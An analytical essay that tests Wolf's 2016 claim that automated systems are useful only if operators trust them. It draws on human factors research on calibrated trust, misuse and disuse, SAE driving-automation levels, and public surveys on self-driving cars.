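# Trust and the use of automated systems: Maurer et al. (2016) and the evidence from driving

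## The claim in Maurer et al. (2016) and the terms needed to judge it

Trust in automation is a topic in human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define automation as technology that selects or transforms information, makes decisions or controls a process. An aircraft autopilot fits this definition, and so does adaptive cruise control, which holds a car at a set speed and keeps its distance from the car ahead. An operator is anyone who supervises or uses such a system, including a driver. Lee and See mention paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the controllers' benefit. They also mention the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let a faulty navigation system take the ship off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Researchers have looked to trust to explain both why operators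 reject useful automation and why they rely on faulty automation.

Ingo Wolf stated a strong version of this idea in 2016, writing that automation is useful only if its operators "trust the technical system and thus also use it". The sentence comes from Wolf's chapter, "The Interaction Between Humans and Autonomous Agents", in *Autonomous Driving*, a volume on the technical, legal and social aspects of self-driving vehicles edited by Markus Maurer, J. Christian Gerdes, Barbara Lenz and Hermann Winner. Wolf aims to work out which thoughts and feelings designers of automated vehicles need to take into account. Wolf first reviews what psychologists had learned from automation in aircraft and cars, then presents an online survey of how people in Germany pictured autonomous vehicles. The claim about trust comes from the review, not the survey.

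### The problem of the operator who only watches

Wolf introduces trust through an older problem, which is that engineers automate a task because people do it unreliably, then ask a person to watch the machine and step in when it fails. Bainbridge (1983) examined the consequences for industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation*, with some examples from the flight deck. Designers who want to eliminate the operator still leave a person to do the tasks they could not automate. These may be an arbitrary collection, and the person may have little support in doing them.

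One of those jobs is monitoring, and people are bad at it. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments going back to 1950, which showed that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Operators also stop checking a system that has worked acceptably for a long time.

Taking over from the machine is also hard because manual skill fades without practice. An expert who has spent a long time only watching may handle the process like a beginner, overshooting the target and then correcting back. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants might come in a quarter to half an hour before their turn to get a feel for the process. A driver who must suddenly take the wheel has far less time. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the job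 takes more skill than usual. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

Human factors researchers call such an operator "out of the loop". Wolf groups the effects into three kinds: too much or too little trust, the loss of manual and mental skills, and a weaker grasp of the situation and of what the system is doing. Wolf's evidence for the loss of skills comes from aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration urged pilots in 2013 to fly by hand more often. Wolf knew of no study of this loss among drivers of partly automated cars but presumed that they would lose skills too.

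The chapter lists excessive trust among the dangers of automation before Wolf writes about usefulness. The sentence about usefulness therefore sounds less like a plea for trust in context than it does alone.

### The passage and its sources

The sentence opens a paragraph on trust in cars. In the next sentence, Wolf calls generating sufficient trust in automated systems the central challenge of design. Wolf then adds that errors in the automation can erode trust, and that excessive trust, which the literature calls overtrust or complacency, can lead people to monitor and control the automation too little. A little further on, Wolf says more cautiously that a certain degree of trust *can* be an important prerequisite for people's willingness to use driver assistance systems.

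Wolf gives no source for the opening sentence or the one about the central challenge. Wolf first cites a source, Lee and See, for the point about the erosion of trust. Their review supports that point but fits less well with the two sentences before it. Lee and See write that trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it, and their first recommendation to designers is "Design for appropriate trust, not greater trust."

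On complacency, Wolf cites a 2000 paper by Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who were uneasy about the word. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on the use of the term in accident investigations, quotes their objection that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may lie in poor design. The cautious remark about willingness rests on a 2012 paper by Mahtab Ghazizadeh and colleagues on commercial drivers' attitudes towards monitoring and feedback. This is the closest the passage comes to evidence for the opening sentence, but the paper concerns attitudes and willingness, while Wolf's sentence concerns actual use. A system that monitors a driver and gives feedback is also a different product from a car that steers.

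The sentence may still be right, but its support has to come from elsewhere, and it helps to consider the parts of the claim separately. Wolf's two opening sentences combine three propositions: automation helps only if people use it, people use it only if they trust it, and designers should therefore raise trust.

The claim that automation helps only if people use it is close to a truism for any system a person has to switch on. Using automation without relying on it can even be worse than not using it. Bainbridge describes a study by Ephrath (1980) in which performance was worse with a computer aid than without it, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

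Some automation, however, acts whether or not anyone has decided to use it. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when a collision is imminent, and the driver need not turn it on beforehand or even know that the car has it. In *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), SAE International excludes such systems from its classification of driving automation because they intervene only momentarily and do not change the driver's role, though it acknowledges that they perform automated functions. Emergency braking is clearly automation under Lee and See's wider definition, and it can save a driver who has never formed an opinion of it. Trust may still matter where drivers can switch the system off.

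The claim depends mainly on the proposition that people use automation only if they trust it. "Only if" makes trust a necessary condition of use, while Wolf's "thus" suggests that trust also brings use about. Trust is not necessary if people regularly use systems they distrust, and it is not enough if people who trust a system often leave it off. Lee and See describe the second case, in which an operator may trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

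Bainbridge describes a possible example of people using automation without much willingness. At one automated plant, managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. Bainbridge relates this behaviour to the importance of skill and does not mention distrust, so the case shows only that supervision can make operators use automation when they would prefer not to. That is still a reason to be cautious about inferring trust from use.

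The advice to raise trust does not follow from the other two propositions, even if both are true. If operators already trust a system more than it deserves, extra trust will make them rely on it when they shouldn't. Whether Wolf disagrees with Lee and See depends largely on what Wolf means by "sufficient" trust. Their views are close if it means only enough trust for people to use a system that works, but they disagree if it means enough to get people to use the system whatever its quality.

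### Trust, reliance and the ways of using automation badly

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a machine. A driver trusts adaptive cruise control in this sense if they expect it to slow the car behind a lorry while knowing that it might not. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow, such as leaving the braking to the system.

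Some researchers use the word "trust" for the behaviour itself, or for the intention to act. Lee and See advise against this, because workload, self-confidence (here, the operator's belief in his or her own ability to do the task by hand) and other factors also affect what people do. Defining trust as reliance would also make Wolf's claim that use requires trust true by definition, so no experiment could count against it. Researchers can test the claim only if they measure the attitude and the behaviour separately.

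The standard terms for the behaviour come from *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997), which distinguishes use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is voluntarily switching automation on or off, as when a driver engages cruise control on the motorway and cancels it at the exit. Misuse is over-reliance, which appears as failures to monitor the automation or as biased decisions. For example, a driver misuses a steering system that needs supervision by reading messages while it steers.

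Disuse is neglect or underuse of automation, and Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause. For example, a driver might turn off a lane-departure warning because it sounds too often for no reason, and later drift out of the lane without noticing. Professional drivers may do something similar. *From inside the cabin* (2024), a survey of 142 truck drivers in Germany, notes in its abstract that drivers do not always view driving assistants favourably and that they deactivate them. Switching a system off counts as disuse only if leaving it on would have given a better result, and a driver who cancels cruise control on an icy road may well be right to do so. Counting the drivers who turn a system off therefore cannot establish how much disuse there is.

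Abuse, in Parasuraman and Riley's terms, occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the technology. For example, a carmaker might automate all the easy parts of motorway driving and leave the driver to watch the road for hours in case of a rare failure, which is also a form of Bainbridge's irony. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. What looks like a driver's failing may therefore have started with the design, much as Moray and Inagaki said of complacency.

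Parasuraman and Riley list trust, along with mental workload and risk, as a factor that can influence use, but they say that interactions between such factors and large differences between individuals make use hard to predict. Wolf's sentence, published nineteen years later, has no such qualification.

Lee and See recommend calibrated trust rather than greater trust, meaning trust that matches what the system can do. They show this on a graph with the system's capability on the horizontal axis and the operator's trust on the vertical axis. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal. Overtrust lies above the line and may lead to misuse, and distrust lies below it and may lead to disuse. A driver with calibrated trust might leave the steering to a lane-centring system where the markings are clear and take it back where roadworks have covered them. The same degree of trust can be right for one car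 and dangerous in another, so a designer who learns from a questionnaire only that drivers trust a system "a lot" cannot tell whether that trust is calibrated.

### Who watches the road

Whether a driver's reliance on an automated system is appropriate depends on what the system leaves the driver to do. SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels on this basis.

| Level | What the system does | Who watches the road | Who copes when the system cannot go on |
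|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | At most warns or intervenes for a moment | Driver | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 2, partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 3, conditional automation | Does all the driving within set limits | System | Driver, on request |
| 4, high automation | Does all the driving within set limits | System | System |
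| 5, full automation | Does all the driving on all roads and in all conditions | System | System |

NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, describes the levels more plainly. It summarizes Levels 0 to 2 as "You Drive, You Monitor", while at Levels 4 and 5 the system drives and "You Ride". At Level 3, the driver need not watch the road but must be ready to resume driving after a takeover request, the car's signal to take back control. SAE International calls this state receptivity and uses a fire alarm to distinguish it from monitoring, since people notice an alarm when it rings without having watched it beforehand. Looking away from the road for a while is therefore a failure of supervision at Level 2, but Level 3 systems are designed to allow it.

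A level applies to the feature in use, so one car can operate at several levels in a single trip, and its driver has to know which one applies. A level describes the role that the design assigns to the driver, not how the driver behaves. Under the standard, a driver who ignores the road with adaptive cruise control on is still the driver. Trust affects how closely people keep to their assigned role. SAE International considers it most useful to monitor drivers for misuse at Levels 2 and 3, because field evidence had shown no significant misuse at Level 1, and from Level 4 up the system can bring the car to a safe stop by itself. Most of the driving research on trust available to Wolf concerned adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 system, so it covered a level where misuse has apparently been least of a problem.

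Wolf expected that cars would need an available driver for the foreseeable future to take control and make strategic decisions. This has held up fairly well for cars that people can buy. NHTSA describes Level 3 technology as not widely available to consumers and Levels 4 and 5 as not available to them at all. Taxis have gone further. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, runs what it calls a fully autonomous ride-hailing service (Waymo, 2026). Compton (2026) reports in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that the service reached 14 cities in September 2026, when it began opening rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. Bainbridge's problem no longer arises for passengers in these cars, because they don't have to watch the road or respond to takeover requests, but they still have to decide whether to ride.

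## Theory: how trust is thought to lead to use

People deciding whether to switch on lane centring or get into a driverless taxi seldom know how well the system works, and they often have no practical way to check beforehand. Lee and See argue that trust matters most in situations like these, where a machine is too complex to understand fully and conditions change too much for fixed rules. In their view, people then use trust as a shortcut for deciding how far to rely on the machine. Their review sets out a model of how trust forms and affects reliance. They built much of the model from research on trust between people, and they acknowledge that very little research had examined whether influences such as culture and workplace organization work the same way with machines.

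### From information to reliance

The model follows the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein in separating beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour. For example, a driver whose new car has lane centring might read the manual, hear a colleague complain about the same car and watch what the system does on the first few bends. This information leads to beliefs, such as that the system holds the lane where the markings are clear but wanders where the paint has worn away. The driver then weighs those beliefs, partly by feeling, and comes to trust the system to some degree.

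Trust is one of several influences on the next step, the intention to rely on the system. Lee and See also list workload, perceived risk, self-confidence, the effort of engaging the system and the wish to explore how it behaves. A driver following directions in an unfamiliar city may want the system's help even if they trust it too little to use it on the way to work. Even a driver who firmly intends to rely on the system will not do so if they have no time to engage it or have set it up wrongly. If the driver does rely on it, what it does next gives them new information, and the process starts again.

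Trust therefore comes two steps before reliance, and other influences enter at both steps. Researchers who equate trust with the intention place it one step later. *Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) compares Lee and See's definition with that of Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), who define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does. It reconciles the two by calling the attitude "perceived trustworthiness" and treating trust as the decision a person makes after weighing that attitude against perceived risk. One example is a person who claims to trust a navigation system but stays on the usual route. This person trusts the system by Lee and See's definition but, on this occasion, not by the 1995 one. The 1995 definition makes Wolf's claim almost true by definition.

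### What trust rests on

Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information that can support trust. Performance is what the automation does, process is how it does it, and purpose is why its designers built it. A driver using adaptive cruise control may have seen the car slow smoothly behind other traffic many times (performance). The driver may also know that the system measures the gap with radar and may not react to a stationary vehicle (process), and that the maker designed it for motorways rather than town streets (purpose).

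Trust that rests on several of these bases tends to be sturdier than trust that rests on one. The evidence Lee and See cite for this comes from relationships between people, but the reasoning applies fairly easily to automation. If a car fails to brake, a driver who understands the radar can attribute the failure to a known limit and keep using the system elsewhere, while a driver who knows only that the car has always braked has no way to interpret the failure.

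Trust between people often starts with observed behaviour and only later becomes faith in the other person's motives. With machines, the order can be reversed. Lee and See describe an experiment by Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray (1996) in which operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose started with a high level of faith in it. Similarly, a new car's owner who has read an exaggerated brochure may trust the car too much before the first drive.

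People can also take in the same information by different routes. The analytic route is deliberate reasoning, as when a driver counts how often the system has needed help over the past month. The analogical route relies on categories, rules and reputation, as when a driver whose last car steered well infers that this one probably will too. The affective route is emotional. A driver whose stomach tightens each time the car drifts towards a lorry is learning about the system without calculating anything.

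Lee and See think that feelings influence reasoning more than reasoning influences feelings. Part of their evidence is a gambling experiment in which healthy participants began to avoid risky choices, and to show a bodily stress response when about to make them, before they could recognize that the choices were risky. Applying this result to cars is conjecture. There is more direct evidence that trust responds to things unrelated to quality. Lee and See cite studies in which the credibility of websites depended on surface features, and one in which more realistic imagery increased both trust in a target-detection aid and reliance on its cues. Walker and colleagues (2023) note that subjective factors affecting trust do not always match a system's objective reliability. A carmaker could therefore raise trust by making a display more attractive, without improving the steering.

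### How closely trust follows capability

Calibrated trust matches what a system can do. Lee and See add two other properties, resolution and specificity. The examples below use invented figures to show how the three differ. Trust in them means the success rate a driver expects, which leaves out the emotional part.

If a system completes 90% of lane changes without help, a driver who expects 90% has calibrated trust, one who expects 99% overtrusts the system, and one who expects 70% distrusts it.

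Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose a system handles 99% of motorway merges but only 70% of roadworks, and a driver rates it at 85% for both. This is poor resolution, because trust stays the same despite a large difference in capability. If the driver meets merges and roadworks equally often, the system's average success rate is 84.5%, so the driver's overall trust looks almost perfectly calibrated, even though it is 14 points too low at merges and 15 points too high at roadworks. A questionnaire with a single rating for the car would not detect these errors.

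Specificity is the degree to which trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. Suppose the cruise control handles 98% of slowdowns and the lane centring handles 80% of bends. A driver who trusts the car as a whole at 89% has low functional specificity. Temporal specificity concerns change over time. If heavy rain cuts the lane centring's success rate from 80% to 50%, a driver who still expects 80% has low temporal specificity. A driver can have some functional specificity but poor resolution, for example by judging the two functions separately but rating them at 90% and 88%, which barely reflects the difference between them.

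### Comparing the system with oneself

These properties are not enough to predict whether a driver will use the system, because the driver can also do the task by hand. Lee and See report that operators lean towards manual control when their self-confidence is high and their trust is low, and towards automation when their self-confidence is low. The evidence for this pattern comes largely from laboratory experiments. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, propose more specifically that people compare how reliable they think the automation is with how reliable they think they are, and that the result helps determine use. In the simplest form of this hypothesis, people choose automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence.

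As an example of disuse, suppose that automation performs a manoeuvre successfully 95% of the time and a driver does so 90% of the time. The driver knows his or her own ability but believes that the automation succeeds only 85% of the time. The driver therefore performs the manoeuvre by hand and fails 100 times in 1,000, which is 50 more than the automation would have.

In the reverse case, the automation succeeds 85% of the time, but the driver believes it succeeds 95% of the time. The driver hands over the task, which leads to 150 failures instead of 100. This is misuse, and it also causes 50 avoidable failures. The table adds two cases with less obvious outcomes.

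| Automation's true success rate | Rate the driver expects of it | Driver's true success rate | Rate the driver expects by hand | Choice | Failures per 1,000 | Avoidable failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85% | 90% | 90% | By hand | 100 | 50 |
| 85% | 95% | 90% | 90% | Automation | 150 | 50 |
| 95% | 91% | 90% | 90% | Automation | 50 | 0 |
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 97% | By hand | 100 | 50 |

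In the third row the driver distrusts the automation a little, but this does no harm because trust still exceeds self-confidence. In the fourth row trust is perfectly calibrated, but disuse still happens because the driver overrates their own skill. Wisniewski and colleagues describe the opposite mistake, in which a person who judges a navigation system accurately may still follow it when they shouldn't because they have too little confidence in their own navigation. Dzindolet and colleagues expect overconfidence to be common, since people tend to overestimate their abilities in many areas.

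The rule also means that more trust need not lead to more use. If a driver's self-confidence is 90%, raising their trust from 60% to 85% will not lead them to use the system. A driver who expects a parking system to succeed only 60% of the time will still use it if they expect to manage only half the spaces unaided. Wolf wrote of "sufficient" trust, and on this account the amount that is sufficient depends on the driver and the task.

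The calculation assumes that all failures are equally bad. If a failure of the automation did three times as much damage as a driver's mistake, its 50 failures would count as 150, and driving by hand would be the better choice despite the driver's lower success rate. The calculation also assumes that either the driver or the automation does the whole job, but with partial automation the driver is supposed to watch the system and correct it. A driver who caught 40 of the automation's 50 failures would leave only 10, far fewer than either would have alone, while one who looked away and caught 10 would leave 40. Both drivers would be right to switch the system on. Drivers often misuse a Level 2 system by not watching it properly, which a simple choice between manual and automatic control leaves out.

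### How use affects trust

Lee and See describe trust and reliance as a loop. A person who distrusts a system is unlikely to use it, and so learns little that could correct the distrust. For example, two drivers might each know that they succeed 90% of the time by hand, and have cars with the same system, which succeeds 95% of the time. Perhaps because of a colleague's remark, one expects the system to succeed 92% of the time and the other expects 88%. The first driver uses the system, sees it work and gradually comes to expect 95%, while the second never turns it on and may go on expecting 88% for years. Lee and See suggest that small initial differences like this may help explain why people vary so much in their trust in automation.

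Trust depends more on use for some systems than for others. A driver can see whether a blind-spot warning light is right without acting on it, but has to turn lane centring on to see how well it steers. Lee and See think this may be one reason why trust in automatic controllers does not fully recover after a fault, even when the controllers become more reliable, because operators who have gone back to manual control do not see the improvement.

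Experience with a system does not always correct a driver's overtrust, because people may check a highly trusted system less often. For example, a driver might expect a system to succeed 95% of the time when it actually succeeds 85% of the time. In 100 manoeuvres, the system fails 15 times. If the driver is paying attention during only a third of those failures, and the others happen to cause no harm, the driver notices five failures, as many as they expected.

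Trust also takes time to change. Lee and See report that a first-order differential equation can describe the delay. With *T* for trust, *C* for the system's capability and *τ* for a constant that sets the speed, the simplest equation of this type is d*T*/d*t* = (*C* − *T*)/*τ*, so the gap between trust and capability shrinks by a fixed share in each period. Suppose a faulty software update cuts a system's success rate from 95% to 75%, and the gap halves each week. A driver's trust would fall from 95% to 85% after one week and 80% after two. A driver whose self-confidence is 90% would keep relying on the system for about three days after it had become the worse choice.

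In this loop, use is a cause of trust as well as a result, which complicates Wolf's claim. Lee and See write that in most cases people must rely on automation for their trust in it to grow. If so, drivers who use a system will usually trust it more than drivers who don't, even if they first switched it on for a reason other than trust. Later studies have pooled measurements of the link between trust and reliance, but these measurements alone are not enough to establish which came first.

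### Where differences in trust come from

Hoff and Bashir (2015), in a later review also called *Trust in Automation*, examined 101 papers from January 2002 to June 2013, containing 127 eligible studies. They sort the sources of variation in trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's enduring tendency to trust automation. Zhang and colleagues summarize it as varying with culture, age and gender, among other things. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as the difficulty of the task and the operator's state. Learned trust comes from a person's knowledge of the system and experience with it. For example, a driver may be wary of machines in general and warier still in fog, yet trust this particular car after a year of commuting in it.

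A carmaker can do little about a buyer's disposition to trust, so design can mainly influence learned trust. A trusting disposition is also not necessarily dangerous. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant, while people who scored low detected 18.7%. They compare this with findings that people who readily trust others are no more gullible than other people.

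Hoff and Bashir's review is less useful for testing whether people must trust an automated system to use it, because it also included studies that measured a "trust-related behavior" instead of trust itself.

### Use without trust, and trust without use

Under the model, people can use automation that they do not trust much. An overloaded driver may hand over the steering to attend to something else. Dzindolet and colleagues predict that people will use automation more as their number of tasks grows, since each extra task makes it harder to do this one by hand. A lorry driver may switch on a system because the employer requires it, much as the operators in Bainbridge's example left their plant on automatic while managers were present. For a person who cannot drive, a driverless taxi may be the only way to reach a hospital appointment. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes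 of Trust in Automation*, lists dependence on the automation, compared with other ways of doing the task, separately from its reliability. People may also use a system out of curiosity. Lee and See mention operators who knowingly accept worse performance to learn how a system behaves.

A defender of Wolf could reply that all these people trust the system a little, since nobody would get into a taxi they expected to crash. This is probably true, but if "trust" means only that a person thinks using the system is better than the alternatives, then saying that people use what they trust adds little to saying that they choose what they prefer. People can also switch a system on without leaving the task to it. The lorry driver may obey the employer by switching it on, but keep both hands tight on the wheel. Trust may therefore affect how closely people watch a system more than whether they use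 it.

People also leave trusted systems unused when they have too little time to engage them or when engaging them is not worth the effort. Lee and See take the point about effort from Alex Kirlik's 1993 work. The point is partly about what people should do. For example, a driver who joins the motorway for a single junction may sensibly leave lane centring off.

People also have reasons for not using an aid that have little to do with its reliability. Dzindolet and colleagues describe an experiment in which students looked for camouflaged soldiers in photographs, then chose whether a reward should depend on their own answers or on those of a computer aid. Only 23% wrote that they ignored the aid because they trusted it less than themselves. Some wrote that basing the reward on their own performance seemed fairer. People's explanations of their own choices are weak evidence, and some of the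 others may have distrusted the aid without writing so. Still, the answers suggest that distrust is one of several reasons for disuse.

Philosophers separate trust from use for a different reason. Annette Baier argued in 1986 that a person we trust can betray us, while something we merely rely on can only disappoint us. We may be annoyed when an alarm clock fails, but it would be odd to feel betrayed by it. On this view trust involves expecting goodwill from someone, so strictly speaking nobody can trust a car, and Wolf's claim would be false of every machine that people use. Lee and See avoid this result by defining trust more broadly, so that expecting competent performance is enough. They concede that automation has no intentions of its own, but add that it embodies its designers' intentions. A driver whose car fails in a way the manufacturer had concealed could reasonably feel betrayed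 by the manufacturer.

### The objection that "trust" is only a label

Some critics doubt that concepts of this kind explain behaviour at all. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argue that human factors research is prone to "folk models", everyday ideas presented as scientific ones. They argue that such models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that no evidence can refute them, and that researchers apply them to situations they were never meant to cover. Their main example is complacency, but the argument could also apply to trust. If the only evidence that a driver lacked trust in a system is that the driver left it off, then citing lack of trust relabels the behaviour without explaining it.

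Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) took the criticism to cover trust, mental workload and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on around them). They replied that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, bodily signals and people's own ratings, that the concepts are distinct from performance, and that claims about them can be proved wrong.

De Winter and Eisma (2024) continue the argument in *Ergonomics & Human factors*, maintaining that the field's main concepts are inconsistent and predict little. They note that three of the six items in the most widely used workload questionnaire measure task demands, although textbooks insist that workload and task demands are different. Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, reply that the 2008 paper had "thoroughly debunked" Dekker and Hollnagel's critique. They cite Endsley's own analysis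 of 243 studies, in which 89% of the studies with objective measures of situation awareness found that these predicted performance, with an average correlation of 0.46. A correlation of that size corresponds to about a fifth of the variation in performance, which is useful but leaves most of the variation unexplained. Because the analysis concerns situation awareness, it does little to settle the dispute about trust.

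The 2008 reply seems right about the simple rule, because a researcher can ask drivers to rate the system and themselves before a journey, predict from the ratings who will switch the system on, and be wrong. Lee and See's full model is harder to refute. If a driver with high trust leaves the system off, a supporter of the model can always attribute this to workload, effort, perceived risk or lack of time, and Dekker and Hollnagel's second charge then has some force. Researchers can address this by measuring these influences or holding them constant, as Wisniewski and colleagues recommend for any experiment that treats use as a sign of trust.

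Dekker and Hollnagel would prefer researchers to focus less on inferred states of mind and more on what people do. This approach would work well for some questions about driving. An engineer who wants to know whether drivers watch the road, for example, can record where they look without asking about trust. The approach is less helpful for explaining why someone has never switched a system on, because there is no behaviour with the system to record.

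## Surveys: what people say about trusting self-driving cars

Surveys can show how many people say they trust self-driving cars and whether the same people say they would use them, but not what people do in the cars. Most respondents have to answer from imagination. Nearly everyone in the survey that makes up the second half of Wolf's chapter had to, because nobody in Germany could yet buy or hail a self-driving car.

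### Wolf's survey of April 2014

Wolf ran the survey online with three other contributors to the volume, Rita Cyganski, Eva Fraedrich and Barbara Lenz. A market research company recruited and paid the participants, and 1,363 people finished the questionnaire. Wolf left out 230 who had answered the roughly 210 questions in less than 1,000 seconds, then removed 133 women at random to restore the balance between the sexes. Of the remaining 1,000 people, 44% said they knew nothing about autonomous driving.

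Each participant read a short description of one of four systems, so 250 people judged each. With valet parking, the car drives off and parks itself after its occupants get out. The motorway pilot drives the car on motorways while a driver stays available, and full automation extends this to other roads. A vehicle on demand has no human driver and comes when called. Wolf calculated trust from four statements that participants rated from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree).

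| System | Average trust (1 to 6) | Willing to use it | Wanted to be able to retake control or stop at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valet parking | 3.45 | 53% | 81% |
| Motorway pilot | 3.36 | 42% | 82% |
| Full automation | 3.28 | 45% | 88% |
| Vehicle on demand | 3.10 | 35% | 84% |

All four trust scores are slightly below 3.5, the middle of the scale. Only the highest and lowest differ significantly, and the gap between them is about a quarter of a standard deviation, so the two groups' answers overlapped a great deal. Willingness to use the systems shows the same pattern, differing significantly only between valet parking and the vehicle on demand. The order of the two systems in the middle could easily be due to chance.

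Valet parking may have come first because it puts people at less risk. Trust, in Lee and See's sense, involves vulnerability, and nobody is on board while the car parks itself. The owner might worry about a dented door, but a passenger in a vehicle on demand might fear being killed. Participants could therefore have scored the two systems differently even if they thought them equally capable.

Wolf also asked which of ten emotions people would expect to feel. Fear and powerlessness dominated for the three systems that carry people, while valet parking drew the most satisfaction, relaxation and happiness. Wolf considers the feeling of being at the mercy of outside forces a major hurdle to acceptance. Consistent with this, large majorities wanted to be able to step in, and most people wanted to keep watching traffic. Among those who read about the motorway pilot, 32% wanted to stop paying attention,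 compared with 48% of those who read about full automation.

When participants placed themselves on a scale from passenger (1) to supervisor (10), the average was 6.36. They leaned towards supervising, which means watching a machine and stepping in when it fails. Bainbridge had described this as a job that people do badly, so a carmaker that gave respondents that role might win their trust but make the car less safe.

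### Trust in a car that respondents have to imagine

The survey measured trust in a system described in a paragraph of text. A respondent who gave the motorway pilot a 2 might have doubted that engineers could build it, or pictured a much worse system than the one Wolf had in mind. There was no real system to compare the scores with, so they cannot show whether anybody trusted the technology too much or too little. Wolf acknowledged that future studies would have to check how well such answers apply when people deal with real automated vehicles.

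Another weakness of the trust score is that one of its four statements, "I can imagine relying on such a system in my everyday mobility", is close to a statement of intention. People who agree with it will tend to say they are willing to use the system, because the two items measure nearly the same thing.

Because of this overlap, one badly placed statement could produce the entire correlation between "trust" and willingness to use a system. Suppose that the four statements are unrelated to one another and vary equally. If the statement about relying on the system correlates with willingness at 0.8 and the other three do not correlate with it at all, the total score will still correlate with willingness at 0.4. Answers to statements in a real trust scale usually go together, so the actual effect would differ.

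### Acceptance models

Much survey research on why people adopt technology builds on the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis published in 1989 to explain why people use computer systems at work. The model starts from two beliefs, perceived usefulness (how much a person thinks the technology would help them do something better) and perceived ease of use (how little effort they expect it to take). Both beliefs raise the person's intention to use the technology, which then leads to use. Perceived ease of use also raises perceived usefulness.

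A person who misjudges a word processor may lose an afternoon's work, while a person who misjudges a car may lose a good deal more. Researchers who apply the model to automated driving therefore often add trust. In a typical version, trust raises intention directly and also makes the car seem more useful, since a car that you expect to crash is not much help in getting to work. With *T* for trust, *E* for ease of use, *U* for usefulness and *I* for intention, all measured in standard deviations from the average, this gives two equations:

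*U* = *aE* + *bT*

*I* = *cU* + *dE* + *eT*

The total effect of trust on intention is *e* + *bc*. If *b* is 0.4, *c* is 0.5 and *e* is 0.3 (invented values), the total is 0.5. The model then predicts that somebody whose trust is one standard deviation above average will have an intention half a standard deviation above average, if ease of use is the same.

In a 2015 paper, Jong Kyu Choi and Yong Gu Ji fitted a model of this type to answers from 552 drivers and found that perceived usefulness and trust were both major predictors of intention to use an autonomous vehicle. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) also calls trust, along with perceived safety, critical to the adoption of highly automated vehicles, citing a 2025 study by Peng and Robinson-Tay.

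Results like these agree with Wolf's claim but do not establish it, because researchers choose which variable influences which before they fit the model. If trust and intention correlate at 0.5, a model in which intention leads to trust fits those two answers as well as one in which trust leads to intention. People who already like the idea of sleeping on the way to work may talk themselves into trusting a car that would let them.

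Trust and intention could also share a cause. If enthusiasm for new technology correlates at 0.7 with each of them, trust and intention will correlate at 0.49 (0.7 × 0.7) even if neither affects the other. People also like to be consistent when they answer similar questions a few minutes apart. And a model fitted to answers about intention doesn't show whether people who intend to use a self-driving car go on to use one.

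Even if the correlation between trust and intention did reflect cause and effect, it would not show whether people use automation *only if* they trust it. A coefficient describes how intention rises with trust on average, and it can be large even when many people with little trust still intend to use the system. Counting those people would be a more direct test.

Some people who have little trust in driverless taxis still do not rule them out. YouGov asked 1,002 US adults how much they would trust one, and 4% answered "a great deal", 18% "a fair amount", 34% "not very much" and 40% "not at all". In the same poll, 53% rejected driverless taxis under all circumstances. Even if all of them were among the 74% with little or no trust, at least 21% of the sample had little or no trust but did not rule the taxis out. YouGov also polled 1,000 British adults, of whom 79% had little or no trust and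 59% would not feel comfortable in a driverless taxi under any circumstances, so at least 20% had little or no trust but did not rule out feeling comfortable in one.

Some of these people may still trust the taxis enough to take a short ride on a dry day, since 29% of the US sample said they would feel comfortable only in good weather.

### Public opinion in 2025 and 2026

AAA, the American motoring organization, runs a yearly survey that asks about trust directly. In the 2025 survey, as reported by InsideEVs, 61% of respondents were afraid of self-driving cars, 13% trusted them and 26% were unsure. AAA presented this as a slight improvement, because only 9% had expressed trust a year earlier. According to Kelley Blue Book's *Survey*, the figure had been 15% in 2022, and the 2025 sample of 888 adults had a margin of error of 4.4 percentage points, so these changes mean little. The three answers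 add up to 100%, which suggests that respondents had to choose between fear and trust, although people can feel both, as many nervous airline passengers do.

Other pollsters have asked about comfort, safety or willingness. Bishop's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey. Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car* reports the Transportation Heartbeat of America survey, one of the largest of these polls. The table compares these two surveys with YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a British poll by YouGov (2026) and Marist Poll's *Majority of Americans Not Likely to Ride in Self-Driving Taxi* (2025).

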